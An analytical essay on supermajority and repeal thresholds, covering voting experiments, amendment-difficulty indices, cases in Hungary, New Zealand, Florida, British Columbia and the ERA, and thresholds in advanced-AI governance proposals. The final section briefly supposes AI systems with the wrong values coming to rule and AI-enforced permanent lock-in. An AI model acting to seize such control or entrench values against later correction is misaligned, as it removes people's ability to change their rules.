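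Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a permanent commitment, because an agreement ended the game and gave up the chance of a larger sum. It supports the claim in several models that a low threshold makes groups too quick to decide. It doesn't show that two thirds is better than a simple majority, since both rules require two votes in a group of three. The person who gained most from waiting also had a vote. When the benefits of waiting go to people who aren't born yet, nobody with a vote has the same personal reason to use a veto.

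### People who choose their own threshold

To test whether people would choose good voting rules, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, asked 130 people in groups of five to set thresholds for 21 projects. The participants knew how large the gains and losses might be, but not whether they themselves would win or lose. In one example, each member had a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 (*G*) and a one-third chance of losing €5 (*L*). The formula *L* / (*L* + *G*) gives a threshold of 5/7, so the project should need four votes out of five. With three supporters and two opponents, the group would lose €4 overall.

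Participants correctly chose higher thresholds when potential losses were larger, but they didn't adjust them enough. Fewer than half of their choices were the best available. Their choices would have lost the groups more than a third of the possible gains if everyone then voted selfishly, as most did. In a third of the cases the best rule let a single member decide the outcome, yet 73% of participants never chose such a rule. Participants also raised the threshold when losses became more likely, which is unnecessary because having more losers already means more votes against.

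The participants seem to have disliked extreme rules of any kind. Only 4% chose majority rule more than half the time, so they weren't simply attached to it. The same taste for moderation could help explain why constitutions so often settle on two thirds, whatever the stakes. If so, the popularity of that threshold is poor evidence that it would suit a permanent commitment.

In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let 17 groups of five choose how many votes they would need to pick a point on a grid. Members lost more money the further that point was from their own favourite, and the group paid a fee for every vote it collected. Participants wanted a threshold of 2.2 votes on average when the fee was high and the losses from distance were small, and 3.7 when the fee was low and the losses were large. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's theory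 well, though no group chose unanimity.

Hoffer and Niederjohn also report that groups with easier rules earned more. This finding is much weaker. Groups chose their own rules, so those that picked a low threshold may have differed in other ways. Two of the reported average profits for groups requiring only one vote, $318 and $178.50, exceed $150, the most that five people with $30 each could have earned under the stated rules.

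Participants in these experiments could leave after an hour or two with a little money and no further obligations. The experiments are good evidence that thresholds change how people bargain, but they can't show whether a rule would keep its support for a century or how people would treat opponents who had permanently lost something important. Evidence about such long periods and high stakes comes mainly from constitutions.

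### Measuring how hard a constitution is to amend

Two thirds and three fifths are the usual thresholds for amending a constitution, but countries combine them with other requirements, such as a referendum, a second vote after an election or the consent of regional governments. To compare countries, researchers turn these combinations into a single score. The best-known index, published by the political scientist Donald Lutz in 1994, adds points for each body that must approve an amendment, with more points for higher thresholds. Among 32 countries, the United States scored 5.10, second only to Yugoslavia, while New Zealand scored 0.50. Lutz found that countries with higher scores amended their constitutions less often, and that longer constitutions needed more amendments.

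Lutz based the points on the experience of American states, but a requirement that is a serious obstacle in Ohio may be a formality elsewhere. Other rankings have similar problems. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes one that puts Germany and Japan in the top group with the United States, Switzerland and four other countries. Germany has amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949, while Japan didn't amend its constitution at all in the document's first 75 years. Both countries require a two-thirds majority in each of two chambers. Japan also requires a referendum, but no proposal got that far in those years.

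*Measuring Amendment Difficulty*, a chapter on rankings of how hard constitutions are to amend, concludes that none is reliable because they score only the written rules and omit everything else that affects difficulty. If so, a weak relationship between scores and amendments could mean either that thresholds matter little or that the scores measure difficulty poorly.

### Amendment cultures

*Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* observes that scholars agree little about how constitutional change works in practice. Lutz found that constitutions with harder amendment rules were amended less often, as did Dixon and Holden in their study of American states. Several other studies found no clear effect. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) argues that a country's amendment culture, its shared attitudes about whether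 amending a constitution is desirable, predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does.

Researchers have used the rate at which each country amended its previous constitution as an indirect measure of its attitudes toward amendment, on the theory that habits carry over from one constitution to the next. But countries often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so a low rate under the old one may be an effect of the rule rather than the culture.

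A country's record of amending its previous constitution can be a misleading measure of its culture of amendment. The Articles of Confederation, the previous constitution of the United States, were never amended, so by this measure the country began with no such culture. But any amendment needed the consent of all thirteen states, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked one that would have allowed an import duty. Americans wanted amendments and could not pass them, which is evidence that the rule mattered.

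Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, used a separate measure of culture instead. They compared up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries with the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national cultures. More individualistic and long-term-oriented societies amended their constitutions more often, and those less comfortable with uncertainty amended them less. Tarabar and Young also note that measures of rigidity often have no significant relationship with amendment rates, or even the opposite of the expected one. Hofstede's scores came originally from surveys of IBM employees around 1970, so they are a rough guide to the attitudes of people who wrote or amended constitutions in other periods.

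### Strict rules as a ceiling

The political scientist George Tsebelis thinks researchers have missed the effect of rigidity because they looked for the wrong pattern. Strict rules can stop people from amending a constitution, but people may not want to amend it even when the rules make it easy. Countries with strict rules should therefore all have few important amendments, while countries with easy rules should vary, some amending often and others hardly ever. Researchers who compare averages could easily miss this, because many countries with easy rules would also have few amendments.

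Tsebelis (2022), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, tested the idea on 94 democracies with a statistical model that lets the spread of amendment rates vary with rigidity. He scored rigidity by counting veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a change. The results fit the expected pattern, and the fit improved when he gave more weight to substantial amendments than to minor ones. He concluded that low rigidity is necessary for significant amendments but does not guarantee them.

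Tsebelis took the rigidity scores only from the text of each constitution's amendment rules. This improved on his earlier work, which used a measure that partly reflected how often countries amended their constitutions, and so risked using amendment rates to explain themselves. His *Changing the Rules* (2025) extends the analysis to more than 100 democracies. The publisher's summary reverses the conclusion, describing strict rules as necessary for amendments to be rare and minor. That version is less plausible, because people who are content with a flexible constitution may rarely amend it.

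Party politics explains some of the remaining variation. Mussel argues in *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate* that the number of veto players depends on the party system as well as the voting rule. The table gives the smallest number of parties that could pass an amendment in a 100-seat legislature if each party votes as a bloc.

| Seats held by each party | 51 votes needed | 67 votes needed | 75 votes needed |
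|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 40, 35, 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The dominant party in the first legislature can meet a two-thirds threshold alone, but in the third, four parties must cooperate to meet it. In the second, two parties are enough at a threshold of either 51 or 67, but any two can reach 51 while only the two largest can reach 67. A threshold that seems demanding when adopted may therefore become easy or nearly impossible to meet after a later election.

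### Countries that choose their own rules

Even a perfect measure of amendment difficulty wouldn't show whether supermajority rules reduce amendment, because countries don't receive their rules at random. Suppose one country would pass 20 amendments a decade by simple majority but adopts a two-thirds rule that stops half of them. Another country would pass only ten by simple majority and keeps that rule. Both then pass ten amendments a decade, and a researcher who compared them would wrongly conclude that the two-thirds rule had no effect.

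Comparisons can also overstate a threshold's effect. A country whose people are attached to their constitution may adopt a high threshold and have little wish to change anything. It will pass few amendments, but it might have passed just as few under simple majority rule. The way countries choose their thresholds could also explain why Dixon and Holden found fewer amendments under a 60% threshold than under two thirds.

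Failed proposals don't solve the problem, because sponsors seldom put forward an amendment that they expect to lose. They may rewrite it to attract more votes, as in Gilbert's model, or pursue the same goal through ordinary laws. A good test would follow countries that changed only their threshold while demand for amendments was steady, but such cases are rare. Tsebelis's finding is the most convincing of these results because it explains why the averages are so weak, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many fewer amendments a country would pass if it moved from three fifths to two thirds.

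### Reinterpretation and replacement

In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter of *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis distinguishes three levels of political change: adopting a new policy within the constitution, amending the constitution, and replacing it. Each is harder than the one before, and people turn to it only when the previous one isn't enough. A high amendment threshold makes amending harder, so it may push people towards changing policy within the existing constitution or replacing the constitution altogether.

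Courts can greatly extend the effect of constitutional text by changing how they read it. Bloom and Tebbe argue that constitutional change in the United States has always come through court rulings, legislation, elections and social movements as well as formal amendment. For example, the Equal Rights Amendment failed, but from 1971 the Supreme Court used the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, to strike down many laws that treated men and women differently.

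Judicial reinterpretation weakens the argument that a high threshold ensures broad agreement on fundamental matters. Amending the US Constitution requires ratification by 38 states, but five Supreme Court justices can change its accepted meaning. In 2015 the Court established a national right to same-sex marriage by five votes to four. Tsebelis argues that judicial independence requires a rigid constitution, and one reason to think so is that legislators who can easily amend a constitution can also overrule its judges. But rigidity also leaves voters with little recourse when they think the judges are wrong. Researchers can count amendments but have no agreed way to count reinterpretations, so it is hard to establish across countries whether courts reinterpret rigid constitutions more than flexible ones.

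In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), one of the two works reviewed in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied how long national constitutions since 1789 lasted before being replaced. They estimated a life expectancy of 19 years, the same term Jefferson proposed. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, if a wider range of groups had helped make them, and if their text was more detailed.

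The finding on flexibility fits the idea that amendments relieve pressure that would otherwise build until people replaced the whole constitution. The Articles of Confederation, which could be amended only by unanimous consent, are an extreme case. They lasted about eight years before the states replaced them with a constitution that needed ratification by only nine of the thirteen.

But this evidence has the same weakness as the evidence on amendment rates. Politicians who distrust each other may insist on rigid rules, and their constitutions may collapse because of the distrust rather than the rules. The United States is also a large exception. Its constitution is among the hardest to amend but has lasted since 1789, perhaps partly because it has been reinterpreted.

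Every constitution in these records could be reinterpreted or replaced, whatever its amendment threshold. If high thresholds have done limited harm, that may be because people could get around them. A commitment that advanced AI made permanent in practice might allow neither reinterpretation nor replacement, and no country's history provides direct evidence about such a rule.

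## Cases where a threshold decided the outcome

How a threshold works in a particular vote depends on who chose it, whose votes count towards it and who can block the result. Averages across many constitutions reveal little about these details. They are easiest to see in cases where the threshold decided the outcome, as it did in Hungary, New Zealand, Florida, British Columbia and the campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the United States Constitution.

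### Two thirds of the seats in Hungary

In April 2010, Hungary's Fidesz party and its Christian Democratic ally won about 53% of the party-list vote. The electoral system favoured the largest party, so the alliance took 68% of the seats. Changing the constitution required a two-thirds vote in parliament, so Fidesz's leader, Viktor Orbán, could now do it without opposition votes.

The old constitution also required four fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for preparing a new one. But a two-thirds vote was enough to repeal that requirement, and the alliance did so in July 2010. Parliament adopted the new constitution in April 2011 by 262 votes to 44. No opposition party supported the text, but it won 86% of the yes and no votes because two opposition parties boycotted the vote.

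Fidesz then used the same threshold to protect its policies. In Hungary, a "cardinal law" is one that only two thirds of parliament can pass or change. Such laws existed before 2010, but Fidesz greatly extended their scope. The constitution came to reserve around 35 areas for them, including parts of tax and family policy, according to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026). Fidesz also gave its appointees long terms in office. Those on the Budget Council could veto the state budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March. A new government with a simple majority might therefore have been unable to change those parts of tax law or even stay in office.

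| Election | Winner | Share of party-list vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz and ally | 52.7% | 263 of 386 (68%) |
| 2014 | Fidesz and ally | 44.9% | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| 2018 | Fidesz and ally | 49.3% | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| 2022 | Fidesz and ally | 54.1% | 135 of 199 (68%) |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 (71%) |

Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, won 141 seats in Hungary's 2026 election, eight more than it needed to change the constitution (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary election 2026*, 2026). On 13 July 2026, parliament adopted an amendment that removed taxation, public finances, state assets and sales of farmland from the areas that require a two-thirds majority. It also abolished the Budget Council's veto and ended the president's term early. In August the Constitutional Court rejected challenges to the amendment, holding that they in effect asked it to review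 the amendment's content, which it may not do (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

The electoral system that had inflated Fidesz's majorities helped its opponents undo its laws. If the three parties that entered parliament had received seats in proportion to their votes, Tisza would have had about 109 and Fidesz about 79. Fidesz could then have kept its cardinal laws in force despite losing by almost 15 points, because 67 seats are enough to block an amendment.

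Hungary is a strong counterexample to the idea that a two-thirds majority in parliament demonstrates broad agreement. In each of five consecutive elections, a single party or alliance won two thirds of the seats, twice with less than half of the vote and never with more than 55%. For a threshold to measure what people want, it has to be a share of people rather than seats, or the seats have to follow the votes closely.

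Magyar's government has also used its two-thirds majority in some of the ways critics condemned under Fidesz. In June 2026 parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which bars Orbán from returning. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that the government was rushing to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court without due process. Gizińska warns that any later government with two thirds could do the same. But unlike Fidesz's changes, the July amendment lowers many repeal thresholds. If Fidesz returns with a simple majority, it will be able to change tax law again.

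Tisza also plans a more proportional electoral system, so that one party can no longer easily win two thirds of the seats alone, according to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026). Magyar has promised a new constitution after broad consultation. If Tisza passes it with its present seats, before the electoral change takes effect, the text will be much harder to change than Fidesz's was. If a more proportional parliament writes it instead, several parties will have to agree on it first.

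### The matching majority in New Zealand

New Zealand's parliament entrenched a rule in November 2022 and removed it two weeks later. The Labour government was reorganising the country's water services, and many people feared this would lead to privatisation. A working group recommended a ban on privatisation that only 75% of parliament could lift, the same majority that protects the voting age. Labour needed the opposition National Party's votes to entrench the ban at 75%. National had ruled out selling water assets (RNZ, 2022) but refused to support the clause.

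The Green Party proposed a 60% threshold instead. On 22 November, parliament passed the clause by 74 votes to 43 while sitting under urgency, a procedure that speeds up legislation. The 74 votes, from Labour and the Greens, came to about 62% of all members.

The proposed threshold was 60% because of a rule of parliamentary procedure, described in *Does Content Count?* (Oakley, 2024). A proposal to entrench a provision must win the same percentage of votes that repealing it would require. Without this rule, 51% of members could pass a law that only 75% could repeal, and so impose on their successors a requirement they had not met themselves. Under the rule, Labour and the Greens could entrench the ban at 60% but not at 75%.

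This matching-majority principle resembles Rousseau's idea that a law should be as hard to repeal as it was to pass, but it sets only an upper limit on the repeal threshold. A rule that passes with 90% of the vote may require 90%, 60% or a simple majority to repeal, so the principle doesn't force popular rules to become nearly impossible to repeal. Applied strictly, it would also forbid permanent commitments, because their repeal threshold is in effect above 100%, which no vote can match.

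The Greens' proposal exposed a weakness in the principle. A coalition can count its votes and choose the highest threshold it can meet. Each new government could do this for its favourite policies, leaving a successor with 55% of the seats unable to repeal them. Oakley argues that entrenchment should always require 75%, so that governments cannot choose a threshold to suit their own majority. The argument for a fixed threshold is persuasive, but the choice of 75% rests mostly on habit, since no record explains why parliament chose that figure in 1956, although members at the time thought two thirds too weak in a country without an upper house.

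Eight constitutional lawyers objected to the clause in an open letter, arguing that parliament had reserved entrenchment for a few matters fundamental to the constitution and was now extending it to social policy. The New Zealand Law Society's *NZLS statement on the Water Services Entities Bill* called the clause undemocratic because it would bind future governments on a contestable question. Eugenie Sage, the Green member who had proposed it, told the NZ Herald that the clause was necessary to prevent privatisation and that she did not think it could set a precedent. The clause was a mild form of entrenchment because its threshold was lower than the usual 75% and voters could also have removed it by a simple majority in a referendum. The lower threshold also allowed it to pass without any opposition votes.

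Ministers soon called the clause a mistake, and on 6 December parliament deleted it by 104 votes to 10, with only the Greens opposed. After a later general election, three parties formed a government with 68 of the 123 seats, or 55%. This government repealed the whole water reform in February 2024. If the clause had survived, the government would have lacked the 60% needed to lift the ban in parliament.

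Lawyers criticised the clause publicly while the members who had voted for it could still change their minds. No threshold stopped it, and no court ruled on it. In 2023 parliament changed its procedure so that such criticism would come earlier. A committee must now hear public submissions on any proposal to entrench a provision, and parliament may not consider the proposal under urgency. Hearing objections before the vote would matter even more for a permanent commitment, because objections made two weeks afterwards would be useless.

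The section of New Zealand's electoral law that imposes the 75% threshold for changing older entrenched provisions, such as the voting age, is not itself entrenched. On a literal reading, a simple majority could repeal that section first and then change the voting age. Hungary's four-fifths rule wasn't entrenched either, and Fidesz took advantage of this within three months of winning an election. New Zealand's parliaments have respected their rule for more than sixty years because members came to regard it as binding.

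### Florida and the states that refused higher thresholds

The vote that created Florida's 60% threshold in 2006 would have failed the matching-majority test. The table compares it with three later votes.

| Year | Proposed amendment | Votes in favour | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Require 60% for future amendments | 57.8% | Simple majority | Passed |
| 2024 | Protect abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb | 57.2% | 60% | Failed |
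| 2024 | Legalise recreational marijuana | 55.9% | 60% | Failed |
| 2026 | Enlarge the state's reserve fund | 59.3% | 60% | Failed |

Florida's 60% threshold now also applies to any attempt to repeal it. A proposal to return to simple majority rule would fail with 59% of the vote, even though that is a larger share than the one that adopted the 60% rule. In Barbera and Jackson's terms, simple majority rule was not self-stable in Florida, because a majority used it to adopt a stricter rule.

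Supporters of the 2024 abortion amendment had good reason to complain that 43% of voters had beaten 57%. A ban on most abortions after six weeks of pregnancy, which the legislature had passed by simple majorities, stayed in force. The legislature can still repeal the ban by simple majority, so the threshold didn't entrench it. How much that helps the amendment's supporters depends on how well the legislature represents the voters. The threshold did keep abortion rights out of the constitution, where opponents would have needed 60% to remove them.

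The 2026 result is easier to defend. Venkatasubban (2026) reports in *Amendment 1 fails with less than 60% of the vote* that the amendment would have raised the limit on the reserve fund from 10% to 25% of the state's general revenue and required transfers of up to $750 million a year until the fund reached the new limit. Governor Ron DeSantis objected that compulsory deposits would leave lawmakers less freedom to spend on other needs. Legislators can save money without a constitutional amendment, and the high threshold blocked a budgeting rule that future governments might have found hard to remove.

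In 2026 voters in five other states considered stricter requirements for their own ballot measures.

| State | Proposed requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri (August) | A majority in each of eight congressional districts for citizens' constitutional amendments | Rejected, with 19.7% in favour |
| North Dakota (November) | 60% for constitutional amendments | Rejected |
| South Dakota (November) | 60% for constitutional amendments | Rejected |
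| Utah (November) | 60% for citizens' initiatives that raise taxes | Losing by 62% to 38% in early returns |
| California (November) | Two thirds for voter-proposed local taxes that fund specific services | Rejected |

Missouri voters rejected the most extreme proposal, as Winger (2026) reported in *Missouri Voters Overwhelmingly Reject Measure to Cripple Future Initiatives*. If turnout was the same in every district, the proposal would have let about 6% of the state's voters, all living in one district, block an amendment that everyone else supported. Utah's proposed amendment was losing in the early count, Gehrke (2026) reported in *Controversial Utah constitutional amendment losing big across the state*. Its sponsor said he wanted to protect struggling families from higher taxes.

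Legislators put all five proposals on the ballot. In California, the state senate approved the measure by 35 votes to 1 and the assembly by 68 to 2, according to the California Secretary of State. *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes* (Yu, 2026) reports that the voters then rejected it. The measure won 97% of the votes cast by representatives but failed to win a majority of the people they represented. Any scheme that would count the votes of governments as the consent of their populations risks the same mismatch.

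These defeats don't prove that voters object to supermajority rules in principle. Four of the five proposals would have weakened citizens' power to make law without the legislature, and voters may have thought the fifth would too, so they may have been defending that power. In November, Missourians did approve a form of entrenchment, an amendment that prevents legislators from changing or repealing laws passed by citizens' initiative without another popular vote (Kellogg, 2026, *Missourians approve Amendment 6*). Later voters can still reverse those laws.

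California's legislature has proposed a remedy for what happened in Florida. Under its amendment, a citizens' initiative to raise a voting threshold would have to reach the threshold it proposed (Ballotpedia, 2025). This would have stopped a measure like Florida's if citizens had put it forward. It would not have applied to the 2026 tax measure, because that came from the legislature, so the people who write such a rule can exempt their own measures from it.

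### Popular reforms that failed

On 17 May 2005, voters in British Columbia decided whether to replace their system for electing the provincial parliament. A Citizens' Assembly of 160 members, most of whom the province had selected nearly at random, had recommended the single transferable vote, under which voters rank candidates and parties win seats roughly in proportion to their support. The members had spent six weekends learning about electoral systems, attended public hearings and then deliberated for six more weekends.

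Schwartzberg recounts that the government required the reform to win 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in 60% of the electoral districts. The reform won a majority in 77 of 79 districts but failed because it received only 57.7% of the vote, a larger majority than the one that later took Britain out of the European Union.

The party that set these requirements had won 77 of 79 seats under the existing system four years earlier, with 57.6% of the vote. In the referendum, nearly the same level of support was too little to change that system. The threshold was asymmetric because the existing system had never had to win 60% in a referendum.

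Defenders of the threshold can point to the province's later referendums. In 2009, support for the same reform fell to 39%. A third referendum in 2018, on proportional representation in general, required only a simple majority, and again 39% voted for change. A rule that required two successive majorities would also have blocked the reform. But the later votes don't show how people would have judged the new system after using it. The 2005 election had also produced a more balanced parliament, which may have made reform seem less urgent. Since a later parliament could have restored the old system, the risk of trying the new one would have been modest.

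The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, passed the US House of Representatives by 354 votes to 24 in October 1971 and the Senate by 84 to 8 in March 1972. Thirty states had ratified it by the end of 1973 and 35 by 1977, three short of the 38 it needed. Congress extended the deadline from March 1979 to June 1982, but no other state ratified it in time.

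Schwartzberg cites a calculation that seven more votes would have been enough to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment: three in Nevada's senate, two in North Carolina's and two in Florida's. The United States had roughly 7,500 state legislators. The figure probably makes the amendment look closer to success than it was, because opponents would have fought harder for those seven votes if they had expected to lose them. But it illustrates how requiring 38 states can let a few closely divided chambers decide the outcome. Illinois also required a three-fifths vote in each house, and in 1980 the amendment won a majority in the Illinois House but not three fifths.

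The state legislators who could veto the Equal Rights Amendment were unrepresentative of the women it was meant to help, who held only about 12% of state legislative seats in 1982. Women were divided on the amendment, and one of them, Phyllis Schlafly, led the best-known campaign against it. Even so, defenders of supermajority rules can hardly say that the result protected a vulnerable minority.

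For the Equal Rights Amendment, the deadline mattered as much as the threshold. Nevada, Illinois and Virginia ratified it between 2017 and 2020, bringing the total to the required 38 states, but five states had tried to withdraw their approval in the 1970s. In December 2024 the national archivist said that the amendment could not lawfully become part of the Constitution because of the deadline. An amendment on congressional pay, which James Madison proposed in 1789, had no deadline and became part of the Constitution in 1992.

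Adding up approvals over two centuries can produce a supermajority that never existed at any one time. The legislators who approved Madison's amendment in the 1790s could not reconsider in 1992. This did little harm because the rule concerned congressional salaries and a later amendment could change it. Supporters of a permanent commitment could get one state's consent in a crisis and another's decades later, when people in the first state might oppose it. A deadline, or a right to withdraw until the last approval arrives, would prevent this.

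### What near misses leave out

These cases are well known because the threshold changed the result or nearly did, which may be uncommon. Qvortrup and Trueblood reported that Switzerland's requirement to win a majority of cantons decided only nine of 413 referendums. Someone who studied only those nine would greatly overestimate how often the requirement mattered. Cases like British Columbia's also leave out proposals that never reached a vote, so they can't be used to estimate a threshold's total effect.

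A handful of disputes cannot settle whether thresholds do more good than harm, because people judge each result by what they think of the proposal. Someone who supports both abortion rights and same-sex marriage may regret Florida's threshold in 2024 and wish California had used one in 2008, while an opponent of both will probably feel the reverse. A fair test would need a large set of proposals, chosen without regard to their results, and an agreed way to judge both those that passed and those that failed.

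The losers in all these cases also had another chance. British Columbia voted twice more, New Zealand's parliament corrected itself within two weeks, and Florida's campaigners can return with a new amendment. Hungary's opposition had to wait sixteen years and then win two thirds of the seats. People might campaign, bargain and accept defeat very differently if they knew a vote would be the last on its subject.

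## Thresholds in proposals for governing advanced AI

In the past, people could escape an entrenched rule without meeting its repeal threshold. Judges could reinterpret the rule, crowds could overthrow the government that enforced it, and politicians could replace the whole constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make these escapes impossible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that once AGI exists, people could build an institution that would pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

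### How AI could keep a rule in force

The argument begins with preserving information. The drafters of a constitution can't foresee every case, so later judges must interpret the text, and their interpretations change over time. Officials could instead consult an AI system designed to hold the drafters' values, or a digital copy of a drafter's brain, about cases that nobody had imagined when the drafters were alive. Error correction, which computers already use to repair damaged data, would keep the stored system or brain copy exact, and backups in many places would protect it from any local disaster.

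The institution also needs workers who will carry out its goals. Governments have always depended on people who also want other things, such as status or survival, and revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire. Finnveden and colleagues think AI workers could be more faithful, because developers could test them in many simulated situations and perhaps read their thoughts. If a worker's values might have shifted with experience, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask for its judgment. It could also ask many systems with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority.

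Finally, the institution has to survive its opponents. Finnveden and colleagues assume it already has uncontested military and economic power. It could then carry out enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle other parts of space. The remaining threats are remote, such as a more powerful alien civilisation or the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

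The claim is very strong. An institution has an even chance of lasting a million years only if its yearly risk of ending is no more than about one in 1.4 million. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that national constitutions have a life expectancy of 19 years, which implies a yearly risk of about one in 19. AI would have to reduce that risk by a factor of more than 70,000.

One reason for doubt that Finnveden and colleagues discuss is that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen set of values. They reply that if developers never learn how but keep building more capable systems, the result will probably be rule by AI with the wrong values rather than a return to ordinary politics. Another reason is that values might drift as a system learns. A vote among many systems removes only random drift. If every system learns the same fact and draws the same conclusion from it,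 the vote will approve the resulting change in values, just as voters who trust the same false report make the same mistake.

A cautious institution could keep its systems away from any reasoning that might change their values, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological progress, but it might then be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Careful reflection might lead all minds to similar values, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve very different ones. Finnveden and colleagues stress that they are arguing about what is feasible, and they allow that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they couldn't later change.

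Even if the estimate of millions of years is badly wrong, the problem for voting remains. A rule that nobody can remove for 200 years will outlast everyone who voted on it, and lasting that long requires far less than perfect preservation. Finnveden and colleagues think values might stabilise by default, without anyone deliberately choosing permanence, if people stopped dying of old age, technology stopped changing, and AI systems served any goal equally well.

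They think such an institution could last if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This supermajority would be measured by power, so it could leave out most of the world's people.

Lock-in could also protect later voters. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could preserve goals such as democratic decision-making. An institution of this kind could permanently guarantee that a simple majority may change any other rule, which would keep one generation from binding the next. But the guarantee would need a lasting definition of who may vote.

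### Two thirds in a treaty to build AGI

Few proposals for governing advanced AI give an exact threshold. One exception is *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill sketches a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States would develop AGI together. The treaty is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, but he thinks a concrete plan would be useful if political leaders suddenly wanted such a project.

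Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other founding members would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", a status for countries that agree to stop training the most advanced models themselves. Later investors, including companies and individuals, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would have votes.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. These include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and setting its alignment targets (the basic values and aims developers try to give it). An alignment target for a very capable system may come closer to a permanent commitment than anything else in current proposals.

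Suppose first that all the equity carries votes. The United States could then block any major decision alone, but it would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass one. The other founders together have 15, so all the founders voting together could pass a measure with only a third of a point to spare. MacAskill suggests nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If one of the other eight had an average share and withheld its votes, the United States would need votes from non-founders. Those eight couldn't block a measure by themselves, because blocking takes more than a third of the votes and they would have only 25% even with the entire 10% reserve.

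The United States becomes much stronger if some of the equity carries no vote.

| Who holds the rest of the equity | Equity that carries votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23% | 100% | 52.0% |
| Countries and companies each buy half of the 23% | 88.5% | 58.8% |
| Companies buy all 23% | 77% | 67.5% |
| Companies buy all 23%, and the 10% reserve carries no votes | 67% | 77.6% |

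In the third row, the United States has 52 of 77 votes and can pass major decisions alone. The last row is possible because MacAskill gives seats on the governing board only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and almost every country would receive less than that from the reserve. If only board members vote, the reserve may give most countries a financial stake but no vote.

Investors would buy the 23% in stages, so none of it would have an owner at first. Unless the vote total includes unsold shares, the United States would begin with 67.5% of the votes and could set the first alignment targets alone, before other countries had bought the shares meant to restrain it.

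As a second safeguard, the main text of MacAskill's proposal also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the United States would need five others however much equity it held, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share. If governments signed the draft as it stands, the United States might face no real limit on the decisions where MacAskill most wants one.

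MacAskill would give the United States a majority to make the proposal feasible. He thinks the most likely alternative is American domination without any treaty, and that other countries could end up worse off than they would be with a minority stake. He wants a higher threshold for major decisions to constrain the United States. That is a reason to set it above 52%, but it doesn't favour two thirds over 60% or 75%.

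The plan would also use hardware to enforce the vote. If the technology allowed it, the members would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The data centres, half of them outside the United States, would have kill switches. Without these measures, a member that controlled the machines could ignore a vote it had lost. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the switches.

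The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the expiry date would not protect later voters from decisions that outlast the treaty. The project is meant eventually to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and the interim members might choose values for it that nobody could later remove.

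### A repeal threshold that rises over time

The AI company Anthropic took a different approach in its own governance, using a repeal threshold that rises over time. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the arrangement as an experiment. The company wanted to keep stockholders from dismantling the Trust when the stakes were high, but it also expected to find mistakes in the design. It therefore allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and made the required supermajority grow.

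A post called *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the thresholds in the company's 2024 charter. Stockholders could use either of two routes.

| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All voting shares together | 75% | 85% |
| Three separate votes: | | |
| – founders' voting shares | Majority | 75% |
| – first-round investors' shares | Majority | 50% |
| – other investors' voting shares | Majority | 75% |

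Three quarters of the board also had to agree. The board had five directors, three of whom the Trust could elect, so approval took four votes, including at least two from the Trust's directors. This is hard to reconcile with a change made without the Trust's consent. The post's author suspected that Anthropic's description referred to a separate trust agreement, which the company had not published.

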